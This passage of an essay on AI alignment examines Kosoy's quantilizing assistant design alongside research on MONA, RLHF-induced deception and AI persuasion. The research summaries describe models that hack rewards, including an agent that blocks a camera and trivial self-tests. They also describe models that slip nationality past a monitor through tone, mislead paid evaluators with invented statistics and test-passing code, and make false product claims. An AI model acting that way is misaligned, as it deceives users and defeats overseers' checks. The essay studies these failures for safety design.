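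Kosoy accepts that a short forecast is not completely safe, because a hostile AI could appear at any time. In her earlier design, the user's current beliefs provide some further protection, because a user who knows that her future answers might be forged can allow for this in her current answers. The user can also account for forgery in a timeline report, since her stated risk of failure should include it, but in both cases she has to know that the danger exists.

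### The nearest design that anyone has tested

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that also combines short-term optimization with a person's long-term judgment. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Researchers at Google DeepMind developed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone.

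Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because each action gets credit for everything that follows. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action is likely to be:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Ordinary training maximizes:}&\quad \text{reward now}+\text{expected later rewards}\\ \text{MONA maximizes:}&\quad \text{reward now}+\text{overseer's approval now}\end{aligned}$$

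If an early step is useful only for a trick that the overseer doesn't foresee, the step earns no extra approval, so training gives the system no reason to take it. This doesn't depend on the overseer recognizing the trick.

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a second model scored for correctness but not for thoroughness. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to make a difference.

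After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested its program on the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and then submitted a program that returned any list unchanged. Later, it wrote programs that always gave the same answer. The MONA system had the same rewards for each step but received less reward in total. It did better on high-quality tests that neither system had seen, and the result held across ten runs of each method.

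In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's finances 70 percent of the time and her nationality every time. Each correct decision earned one point and each mistake lost one, so a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

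The ordinary system scored above 0.4, although the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA system scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

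The third experiment used a simple program on a small grid, where an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned a point for each box, and a camera ended the round when it saw a box go in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both. Agents that planned far ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent, which optimized one step at a time, did not. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, there was a planning length at which it did so without cheating. In another test, an agent that always blocked the camera stopped doing so after training with MONA.

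These results support the case for short horizons, but the tests were small, and the researchers designed each one so that cheating took more than one step. A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce the expected collusion. The researchers also did not prove that short horizons prevent multi-step cheating in general. A short-sighted system can learn the first part of a trick because it happens to look useful, and then learn the second part.

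### What MONA gives up

MONA can still outperform the overseer it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as she does if her approval accurately predicts how well she would do by herself after each action. Like the performance difference lemma, the proof compares the overseer's usual behaviour with taking one better action and then returning to that behaviour.

However, the system can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and people could usually detect and correct reward hacking.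 They developed it for later systems whose plans people might be unable to check.

### Approval before the action and reports after it

MONA's overseer must give her approval without seeing what the action leads to. To test how much this matters, Farquhar and colleagues changed the loan experiment. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and they used the result as the approval. The system then learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

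Kosoy's design carries a similar risk because the user gives her report *after* the maneuver. Like MONA's overseer, she only forecasts what happens later, but she has already read whatever the assistant wrote during the past hour, and it may have influenced her much as the summaries influenced the fixed copy. The advantage of reporting afterward is that she can recognize an improvement she wouldn't have predicted. If the former colleague sends back an unexpectedly useful suggestion, the researcher can take it into account in the evening, whereas an overseer who had to judge the letter beforehand could not.

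Farquhar and colleagues discuss several ways to produce approval. One of the safest is to have the overseer predict how she would finish the task herself and approve of actions that would help her do so, which is close to what a timeline report measures. They think this is probably too restrictive, because people can judge many plans they couldn't carry out. They prefer that the overseer assume the AI system will continue the work. This would allow the Japanese proposal, but the overseer could no longer be sure of doing as well if she switched the system off.

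They left a fuller comparison of approval methods to later work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) makes such a comparison on the box-pushing task and a harder version of it. It trains two models to estimate the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour or to the cheating behaviour, and combines their estimates into an approval score. It then compares these scores with perfect, noisy and deliberately mistaken approval over several planning lengths. Learned approval is closer to practice than a perfect overseer, but a small grid with a known way to cheat can't show how it would work on open-ended tasks.

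MONA also differs in placing no limit on how unlike a person the system may act. It removes the incentive for tricks that take several steps, but a single action that deceives the overseer still earns full approval. In the programming experiment, for example, the system could have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough that people can evaluate it accurately and the system can't do unacceptable damage within it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how small that would be for a system far more capable than people.

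In Kosoy's design, quantilization limits single steps as well. Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to choose the right fraction and baseline distribution for a quantilizer. The gain condition lets the assistant calculate the fraction, φ, from the user's short-term risk and the spread of her likely reports, but the baseline is still hard to choose. MONA needs only a person's opinion of each step, which is much easier to obtain than an accurate model of everything the user might do in the next hour.

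## When a better report from the user means real improvement

The assistant's only evidence that a maneuver helped is the figure the researcher gives afterwards. If she said 30 percent in the morning and says 35 percent in the evening, her prospects may have improved. But she may also be in a better mood, be wrong about what the funder wants, or have been misled. Quantilization protects her fairly well against unusual forms of manipulation, but much less against moods and mistakes.

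### What a calibrated forecast tells the assistant

A calibrated person has no reason to expect her own forecast to rise. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 25 percent chance that her former colleague will send advice today. If the advice comes, she will put her chance of winning at 45 percent, and if it doesn't, at 25 percent. The average of the two evening figures, weighted by how likely they are, is 30 percent, so she should say 30 percent this morning. If the average came to 33, she would already have grounds for saying 33. With p for the morning figure and q for the evening one:

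$$\mathbb{E}[q]=p$$

The average covers everything she thinks might happen today if she works alone, including all the ways she might spend her time. The assistant changes how likely each of those possibilities is. If her morning figure is 30 percent and her evening figure averages 33 percent over many maneuvers, luck can't explain the difference, because the morning figure already reflected good and bad luck. Either the maneuvers have put her in a better position than she would have reached alone, or they have changed how her figures relate to her position.

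A single rise from 30 to 35 percent is weak evidence of real improvement, since normal day-to-day variation could easily produce it. The assistant needs a rise that it can bring about reliably.

Actual results come in too slowly to settle the matter. Measuring a success rate near 30 percent with a standard error of 2.5 points would take about 340 applications, or 28 years if the researcher finished one a month. Her shorter-term forecasts, such as the chance of finishing the budget by Friday, are much easier to check, but someone who judges her own pace well may still misjudge a funding panel.

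Calibration over a whole year is also not enough. A researcher might be overconfident after lunch with friends and underconfident after reading referees' comments, and the two errors could balance out. An assistant that learned this pattern would arrange more lunches, which would raise her reports without a matching real improvement. For her reports to be safe to optimize, she has to be calibrated on each kind of day separately.

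### Corruption and the brownie

A user's report can improve for a bad reason. In Byrnes's example, the user eats a cannabis brownie while she works, which makes her much more optimistic about her task and much less likely to succeed at it.

An assistant that knew nothing about brownies would avoid them, because they might be a trap. Better knowledge makes matters worse. An assistant that can predict exactly what follows knows that the brownie leads to a very hopeful report, and it selects for hopeful reports whether they are true or false.

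The user is protected because she rarely eats brownies herself. Byrnes supposes that she gives herself a 99 percent chance of eventual success. If she is calibrated and knows what brownies do to her, she eats one at most about 1 percent of the time. An assistant that takes the best of five draws from her usual behaviour therefore picks the brownie at most about 5 percent of the time. Otherwise, it probably does something better than she would have done. Byrnes suggests that this benefit could outweigh the added risk, and Kosoy replied that his account was about right.

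However, his figures leave very little room for real improvement. A user with a 99 percent chance of success can gain at most one percentage point, while raising the risk of a ruinous brownie from 1 to 5 percent would lower her chance by about four points. If the brownie always ruins the task, the assistant can improve her chance of success only if her own chance of eating one is below about 0.2 percent.

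The example works much better for a user who may well fail eventually but probably won't today. Suppose the researcher has a 30 percent chance of winning the grant and a 0.1 percent chance of eating a brownie on any given day. Five draws raise the daily risk to about 0.5 percent, which lowers her chance of winning by less than 0.2 percentage points. A good choice on the other days could easily raise it by more than that.

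The limit does nothing about errors that are part of her ordinary week.

### Reports that move for no good reason

The researcher's reports also change for reasons unrelated to her prospects. She may feel more hopeful after a morning of easy tasks than after a morning on the hardest paragraph, even if the hard paragraph improved the application more. Nobody has manipulated her and the task hasn't failed, so this doesn't count as corruption.

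Noise in the user's report affects the assistant's choice only when the assistant can predict it. A headache that strikes at random is equally likely after every course of action, so it gives the assistant no reason to prefer any of them. But if easy mornings reliably cheer the user up, the assistant will favour them.

To work out how much of a reported rise is real, let g be the real change in her chance of success from spending the day in a certain way, and let n be the part of the change in her report that is unrelated to her prospects. The assistant ranks the possible days by the sum, r = g + n. Suppose that g and n vary independently across possible days, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero.

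Now split g into a part proportional to r and a remainder, g = b·r + e, and choose b so that the remainder is uncorrelated with r:

$$b=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(g,r)}{\mathrm{var}(r)}=\frac{\mathrm{var}(g)}{\mathrm{var}(g)+\mathrm{var}(n)}$$

The covariance of g with r is just the variance of g, because g and n are independent. With normal distributions, a remainder that is uncorrelated with r is also independent of it, so it still averages zero after the assistant has selected on r. However the assistant uses r to select, then:

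$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid\text{selected}]\;=\;\frac{\mathrm{var}(g)}{\mathrm{var}(g)+\mathrm{var}(n)}\;\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{selected}]$$

The table shows what happens when the real change has a standard deviation of 4 points and the assistant chooses from the top 10 percent of days.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Rise in her report | Share that is real | Rise in her actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
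| 0 points | 7.0 | 100% | 7.0 |
| 2 points | 7.8 | 80% | 6.3 |
| 4 points | 9.9 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 8 points | 15.7 | 20% | 3.1 |

When the noise varies as much as the real change does, half of the expected rise in the report is real. The researcher's report rises by 9.9 points, but her chance of winning rises by only 5.0. With noiseless reports, the same selection would have raised her chance by 7.0 points, so noise makes the reported gain larger and the real gain smaller.

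Choosing a different φ doesn't change the share of the reported improvement that is real. This kind of noise never turns a gain into a loss by itself, but it can when combined with corruption. An assistant that treated all 9.9 points as real might accept a risk of corruption that removes up to 6 points, and leave her a point worse off.

If the assistant knows b, it can multiply every reported rise by b before weighing it against the risks. A user who is calibrated after each kind of day has in effect done this already. But b is hard to estimate, because the assistant would need to know how much her real prospects vary. Asking her for the same figure several times would reveal random fluctuation, but not cheerfulness that easy mornings always produce.

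The fixed share also depends on the assumption of normal distributions. With the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, the real share could shrink as selection became stronger, though a report capped at 100 percent limits how far it can shrink.

### When the user is sincerely wrong

Suppose the researcher believes a long list of references impresses the panel, when it actually irritates them. She spends one day in five on the list. After such a day, her report rises by 3 points and her actual chance falls by 2. After any other day, her report falls by 0.75 points and her actual chance rises by 0.5. When she works alone, both changes average out to zero.

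An assistant that chooses from her most hopeful 20 percent of days will work on the references every day. Her reported chance will rise by 3 points a day while her actual chance falls by 2.

Taylor's theorem still applies here, so the assistant causes at most five times the harm that the researcher causes by herself. But somebody has to know how much harm that is, and Kosoy's assistant estimates the danger from the researcher's own forecast. She doesn't know that the references hurt her, so her forecast leaves out this harm. A cap on unusual behaviour also gives little protection against something she does every week and thinks wise.

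A bias in the user's reports can mislead the assistant only if it favours some courses of action over others. If an optimistic user adds ten points to every figure, morning and evening, the error cancels out when the assistant compares the figures.

The assistant in this example has not violated the letter of the Hippocratic principle, because the user believes the application keeps getting better.

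A commenter on Kosoy's post raised a related worry, using chess as an example. Computers are so much stronger than people that many of the moves both rate highly may be good for reasons the people have misunderstood. People would therefore find the game full of "happy surprises", which are happy because a chess engine selects moves that win. Kosoy explained that her assistant selects only for the user's evaluation at the end of each maneuver, so it would not pursue a long-term aim of its own. The commenter accepted this but noted that it "puts a lot of weight on these estimates". This concern is fair, because if the assistant selects only for what the user thinks of a position, nothing makes its surprises more likely to be happy than unhappy.

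### Evaluators with a reason to be accurate

People make such mistakes even when they are paid to be accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. One small model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, while another wrote programs.

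Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two rewards, one modelled on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had noticed that the students relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The last two columns below cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

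| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The trained reading model invented statistics, picked misleading quotations and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students resorted to testing it. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its mistake was easy to see.

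The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment. Those models became more accurate, and the rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose much less.

Automatic detection didn't solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect flaws. It had almost perfectly identified flaws deliberately planted in another model's code, but it did little better than chance on their own model's misleading programs.

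Wen and colleagues don't describe any limit that kept the models close to human behaviour, so the increases in the table don't show how a quantilizer would behave. The starting figures are more relevant to Kosoy's design. Before this training, the reading model had only learned to imitate existing answers and arguments, yet the evaluators already approved more than 40 percent of the wrong answers. If misleading arguments are this common in the baseline, a rule that lets them become up to ten times as common doesn't limit them at all.

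The evaluators had limited time and were unfamiliar with the material, while the researcher has spent weeks on her application. She would probably catch more mistakes than they did in the parts she understands well, but she may not know the panel's taste in references.

### Allowing for known mistakes

If the assistant knew what its user gets wrong, it could allow for her errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when this is possible in principle. The paper describes each outcome by a list of features that the user cares about. Her rating is the sum of the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she values it. A system that knows her beliefs can try to work out her values from her ratings.

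In one example, an evaluator rates several pieces of code, including one with a security hole that she doesn't notice. If she never recognizes a security hole in any of the code, her ratings carry no information about how she feels about them. The ratings are even compatible with her liking security holes, and a system that concluded she did would add more.

The system can solve this problem if she also rates a piece of code with a hole she does notice. Suppose she rates valid code at 2 and the same code with an obvious hole at −3. A hole must then be worth −5 to her. The system can work out that the code she mistakenly rated at 2 is really worth −3 to her, even if she never discovers her mistake.

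Similarly, an assistant that knew the researcher overrates long reference lists could discount her report after a day spent on them, but it can't learn this bias from her reports. Lang and Forré show that a system can use a broader model of a person's beliefs instead of an exact one, provided the broader model can represent everything the true one can and the person's ratings leave no ambiguity about her values. Their proposal to build such a model from large general-purpose AI systems is preliminary, and the paper is purely theoretical.

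The approach also weakens one of the Hippocratic principle's attractions. An assistant that corrects its user's reports relies on its own beliefs where they differ from hers, and Demski warned that an assistant that does this might mistakenly replace some of her values.

### Asking after the results are in

A simpler remedy is to ask people for their opinion after they have seen how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbots that give advice. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of the conversation is predicting whether she will like the product, and the chatbot has just influenced her prediction. If she rates the chatbot after using the product instead, raising her hopes does not improve its rating.

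Collecting such ratings from real customers would be slow, and some of the customers would lose money, so the method simulates what happens after the purchase and shows the result to the evaluator before she rates. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by exaggerating.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to rely on what it told her. Her true benefit was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought something that lacked a feature she needed. If the product suited her, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the feedback for training.

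When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, the customer's satisfaction rose steadily but her true benefit fell below zero, meaning that on average she would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two products had the screen resolution she wanted, though neither did. When it was trained with simulated hindsight, satisfaction and true benefit rose together, and the chatbot told her that none of the products had that resolution. Hindsight also helped when the chatbot gave advice on restaurants and university courses, and it helped in an online study with human participants.

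As with Wen and colleagues' models, the paper describes no limit based on what a human adviser would say. The experiment shows how strongly training can exploit a forecast without such a limit.

The researcher's evening report is only partly hindsight, because the researcher still has to forecast the rest of the month. A longer maneuver would let more results come in before the report, but it would also add risk.

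The assistant could also simulate the panel's verdict and show it to her before she reports. But this would give the assistant a new way to influence her, so its designers would have to make sure it couldn't shape the simulated verdict to raise her hopes.

### What a short conversation can do

Kosoy's design relies on little going wrong within one maneuver, but persuasion can take less than an hour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, a person rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI model that was trying to persuade her, and then rated her agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

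| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 14 points |

The influence extended to behaviour. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

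The AI models' advantage came largely from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

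Of the experiments described here, this version comes closest to a limit based on human behaviour, and it gives Kosoy's approach some support. When models could write only as much as a person does, they were only as persuasive as a skilled person. But the experiment didn't test quantilization, because the models could still choose their words to be as persuasive as possible. The limit also still allows the influence of a skilled person, who can shift someone's opinion by 8 to 10 points in 15 minutes.

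The other AI results come from models that were instructed to persuade and had no limit tied to human conduct. Kosoy's assistant has such a limit and isn't instructed to persuade. It types what the researcher might have typed, so it is unlikely to send her 300-word arguments. The larger figures are better treated as a reason not to add an unrestricted chat window to the design.

The researcher also couldn't rely on noticing the manipulation. In these conversations, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about an issue, only a little smaller than the 7.0 points among those who knew less.

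When the researchers contacted people again, typically about ten months later, the AI models' effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. This is more reassuring for politics than for Kosoy's loop, where the assistant collects the user's report at the end of the maneuver, before any influence has had time to fade. Asking for the report a few days later might help, but a follow-up after several months can't show how much of the effect would fade within days.

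### Questions and rebuttals

Kosoy proposed ways to protect the user's answers in an earlier design, dialogic reinforcement learning, where the assistant asks the user questions to learn about her knowledge and values. The assistant writes each question in a formal language and explains it in ordinary words. The user judges whether the explanation is convincing, then answers the question if she can.

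A question can manipulate the user, so the assistant applies quantilization to its questions, ranking them by usefulness. Kosoy's key assumption is that finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a malicious one.

Suppose 1 in 20 possible questions is useful and 1 in 10,000 is manipulative. With φ at 5 percent, nearly every question the assistant asks can be useful, and at most 1 in 500 will be manipulative. If 1 in 100 possible questions is manipulative, up to 1 in 5 of the questions it asks could be manipulative at the same φ. Over time, the assistant should also learn what corrupts the user and avoid it more.

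The assumption is plausible for short, simple questions, such as whether the researcher would rather submit early. It is less plausible for long explanations, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators often accepted misleading ones. The researcher's own behaviour can't serve as the baseline either, because she doesn't normally ask herself questions in a formal language. The designer would need another source of questions and a reason to believe few of them are manipulative.

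Kosoy also expected users to change their minds and contradict themselves. Her assistant gives later answers priority over earlier ones. When two answers conflict, it explains the conflict and asks the user to resolve it. This could remove some of the noise, but it can't expose a mistake the user makes consistently.

To guard against deceptive explanations, the assistant also writes a rebuttal that tries to refute its own explanation. Kosoy suggests that one might justify this by treating each argument as evidence. A one-sided argument is then like selectively presented evidence, and the rebuttal can supply what the argument left out.

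The same method could work for timeline reports. Before the researcher gives her evening figure, the assistant could present the best case that her prospects have not improved, for example by pointing out that panels dislike long reference lists. Such a rebuttal could correct a sincere mistake, which quantilization can't do.

A rebuttal could also mislead the researcher in the other direction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the longer of two opposing texts might persuade her whether or not it was right. Keeping both texts to the same short length would reduce this problem. But she would not have written a rebuttal herself, so her baseline policy doesn't limit what it may contain.

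Kosoy saw a similar danger in letting the user ask the assistant questions. A detailed answer about a possible future could expose her to whatever corrupts people in that future. Kosoy suggested keeping the answers short, or designing the assistant to recognize and withhold dangerous material. The second option requires the assistant to know in advance what would corrupt the user.

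## Repeating the intervention

A single short intervention usually achieves little. In the half-hour example, the assistant could guarantee the researcher only about a quarter of a point. The design therefore relies on many interventions in a row. Risks and gains both accumulate, but at different rates.

### The procedure

With the gain condition as its test, the loop looks like this for maneuvers of one hour:

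1. Ask the user for a timeline report. Call her chance of eventual success v, and her chance of failure or corruption within the next hour ε.
2. Predict the courses she might take over the next hour if left alone, the probability of each, and the report she would give after each.
3. For every φ from 100 percent down to a fixed minimum, calculate M(φ), the average predicted report in the most hopeful fraction φ. The guaranteed gain is M(φ) − ε/φ − v. Keep the φ with the largest gain.
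4. If this gain is no larger than a safety margin, delegate. The user acts for the hour, and the assistant records what she does. Go to step 6.
5. Otherwise, draw one course at random from the most hopeful fraction φ, in proportion to the baseline probabilities, and carry it out.
6. Stop if the task is over or the user has switched the assistant off. If not, return to step 1, where her new report also serves as the reassessment of the last hour.

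Kosoy's outline has neither the safety margin nor the fixed minimum. The margin allows for errors in the assistant's predictions, and the minimum matters once something has gone wrong.

If the predictions are accurate and the user is calibrated, the gains add up as in the performance difference lemma, even when some rounds are delegated or corrupted. Let w be her true chance of success alone, counted as zero once corruption has occurred. On average, w rises with each maneuver and stays the same when the assistant delegates, and it cannot fall once it is zero. So, whatever has happened up to round k:

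$$\mathbb{E}[w_{k+1}\mid\text{history up to round }k]\;\ge\;w_k\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathbb{E}[w_n]\;\ge\;w_0$$

A researcher who starts with a 20 percent chance has at least a 20 percent chance with the assistant, however many rounds it makes.

### How corruption adds up

This guarantee is about an average, which can rise along with the risk of corruption. If each of ten maneuvers carries a 1 percent risk, the total risk is at most 10 percent, and about 9.6 percent if the risks are independent. Suppose each maneuver also raises the researcher's chance of success by five percentage points if nothing corrupts her.

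| Maneuvers | Chance if uncorrupted | Risk of corruption so far | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 45% | 4.9% | 42.8% |
| 10 | 70% | 9.6% | 63.3% |
| 15 | 95% | 14.0% | 81.7% |

She does very well out of this on average, but by the end she has about one chance in seven of having been misled.

Corrupting the user eliminates her chance of success, so the same risk of corruption does more harm when that chance is higher. Suppose a maneuver adds half a percentage point to her chance but carries a 1 percent risk of corrupting her. If her chance is 20 percent, the maneuver is worth making because it raises the average to 20.3 percent. At 70 percent, it would lower the average to 69.8 percent, so the assistant should delegate. An assistant that follows the test will therefore tend to delegate as success becomes more likely.

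After corruption, the loop continues with false figures. If a forged report puts ε at zero, then ε/φ is zero for every φ, and the test would let the assistant pick the single most hopeful course every time. The fixed minimum in step 3 prevents this because no report can lower it. Counting corruption only as failure is reasonable for the arithmetic, but the outcome could be much worse than a missed grant if the user is under someone else's influence.

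A designer might therefore want to limit the total risk of corruption directly. To keep it below 1 percent over a month of 160 one-hour maneuvers, each maneuver can carry a risk of at most about 1 in 16,000. With φ at 10 percent, the researcher's own risk must then be below 1 in 160,000 per hour, or about one mishap in 80 years of full-time work. A forecast that precise seems very hard to check.

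### One long choice or many short ones

If the assistant chose once among whole months, no complete course of events could become more than 1/φ times as likely as when the user works alone. With a separate choice every hour, each choice can become 1/φ times as likely, given what came before, and these factors multiply:

$$\frac{Q(a_1,\dots,a_k)}{B(a_1,\dots,a_k)}\;=\;\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{Q(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})}{B(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})}\;\le\;\left(\frac{1}{\varphi}\right)^{k}$$

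With φ at 10 percent, ten rounds can make a sequence of actions up to ten billion times more likely than it is under the human baseline. If the researcher has a one-in-ten chance of spending any given hour really well, she will spend ten in a row that way once in ten billion attempts, while the assistant could do it every time.

The benefit of repetition comes entirely from this growth, so a designer can't forbid the growth without losing the benefit. To keep the total factor to ten over ten rounds, φ would have to be 79 percent in each round. Over 160 rounds, it would have to be 98.6 percent, which rules out only the least hopeful 1.4 percent of her hours.

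One critic of quantilizers measures their power in bits of information. Choosing from the top quarter of a person's actions is like sending her a two-bit message about which of her own impulses to follow. By this measure, one round with φ at 10 percent supplies about 3.3 bits, and 160 rounds supply about 530, enough to encode a line of text. The critic concludes that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer with a restricted output. That seems too dismissive for a single round, because a few bits cannot pick out one disastrous plan from billions, but it is a fair warning about a long series.

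The limit on harm still holds under repetition if harm adds up hour by hour and each hour starts from the kind of situation the user would have been in anyway. The total is then at most 1/φ times what she would cause alone. But in a month of work, each hour's choice changes the next hour's situation, so the hours are not separate games. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games". Some harms also can't be assigned to any single hour, because they come from a long sequence of steps that each look normal.

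### Small steps towards a distant goal

A commenter on Kosoy's post based an objection on this. In the commenter's example, an AI thinks it overwhelmingly important to turn off the stars until the universe is colder, and people who find the idea frightening forbid it to do frightening things. Kosoy first answered that a user would practically never decide to turn off the stars, so a quantilizer would practically never do so either. The commenter replied that many ordinary actions could together lead to the stars being turned off, and that an AI that ranked each small action by how well it served that outcome would probably bring it about.

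Kosoy replied that in each round her assistant optimizes only for the user's evaluation at the end of that round. It doesn't plan towards a distant goal while limiting how far it strays in any one hour. The commenter agreed that this answered the story about the stars.

The reply does remove deliberate steering. Suppose some distant outcome depends on ten choices. At each one, half of the most hopeful courses lead towards the outcome, half lead away from it, and the user's reports don't distinguish between them. An AI steering towards the outcome would choose a course that leads there all ten times. Kosoy's assistant chooses at random among equally hopeful courses, so it would reach the outcome about one time in a thousand.

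This changes if the user's evaluations lean slightly in one direction. Suppose the researcher feels slightly more hopeful whenever her application promises more. On Monday the assistant adds a second case study, which she might well have added herself, and on Tuesday a larger sample. By the end of the second week, the application promises to do five years of work in two. She would never have written this version in one sitting. No part of the system aimed for it, but the loop moved toward more hopeful reports as steadily as a planner would have.

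The chance she reports is for the whole task, so it will fall as soon as she sees that the promises are absurd, and the assistant will change course. The danger is errors she cannot see, such as her trust in long reference lists. Suppose her reported and actual chances both start at 30 percent, and each day spent on the list adds 3 points to the reported chance and takes 2 from the actual one. After ten days, she will report a 60 percent chance when it is actually 10 percent.

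The reply therefore depends on the user's judgment rather than the AI's goals, and that judgment has to be free of any steady bias that the assistant can follow. Lasting mistakes matter more than passing moods, because a mood has usually gone by the next morning's report. It would help if the user occasionally compared the current draft with the one from the first day. The loop doesn't include this comparison, since each reassessment covers only the period since the start of the last maneuver.

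### Into unfamiliar territory

Even an unbiased user may have problems when the loop works well. After ten strong maneuvers, the researcher could be in a position she would have reached alone only once in ten billion attempts. Suppose her draft is now far better than anything she has written, and the funder invites her to her first interview.

The assistant has no record of how she prepares for interviews, so its model of what she would do alone becomes guesswork. Her forecasts get worse too. She may be well calibrated about drafts with a 30 percent chance but have no experience judging those with a 70 percent chance, and she may not know what could ruin an interview. If she puts ε at 0.1 percent when it is 1 percent, and φ is 10 percent, the risk of failure or corruption could be as high as 10 percent, while the assistant's calculated limit is 1 percent.

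This is drift, and it weakens the proof that her chance never falls. The proof needs the gain condition to hold in every round. For that, the predictions must be accurate and the user must be calibrated in every situation the loop reaches, including situations new to both the AI and the user.

The assistant can respond by widening its safety margin in unfamiliar situations and leaving decisions to the researcher for a while. It collects new records as she acts, and short-term outcomes show whether her forecasts still hold. This takes time, and it helps only if she can handle the situation alone.

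### Conservative policy iteration

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) presents an algorithm that has a similar structure and treats drift explicitly. It improves a policy step by step, using only rough estimates of which actions are better. Switching entirely to the actions that look best can make the policy worse, because the estimates may be wrong in the very situations the new policy leads to.

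Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, changes the policy a little at a time. At each step, the new policy follows the promising alternative with a small probability α, and otherwise follows the current policy. Let A be the alternative's average advantage over the current policy in the situations that the current policy visits. Let D be the largest gain or loss that the alternative causes in any one situation, and let γ, which is slightly below 1, be the weight on each later step relative to the one before. Then:

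$$\text{improvement}\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma D}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The first term is what the system would gain if it kept meeting the same situations, and the second is a penalty for drifting away from them. The probability that the first t actions all came from the old policy is (1 − α) to the power t. In that case, the system is in a situation the old policy would have led to, so the measured advantage applies. For all other cases, the proof uses the worst case. When α is small, the gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α², so a small enough change always helps if A is positive.

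The guaranteed steps are tiny. Suppose the average advantage is a tenth of the largest possible reward, and the system looks about 100 time steps ahead. The recommended α is then one action in 4,000, and the guaranteed improvement is an eighth of a percent of the largest reward.

Before each change, the algorithm estimates the advantage again under the current policy, and it stops when the estimate is too small to reliably indicate a gain. With high probability, every change raises the reward by at least a fixed amount. Because the reward has an upper limit, the algorithm must eventually stop. If it estimates advantages to within about a thirtieth of the largest reward, it stops after at most 7,200 rounds.

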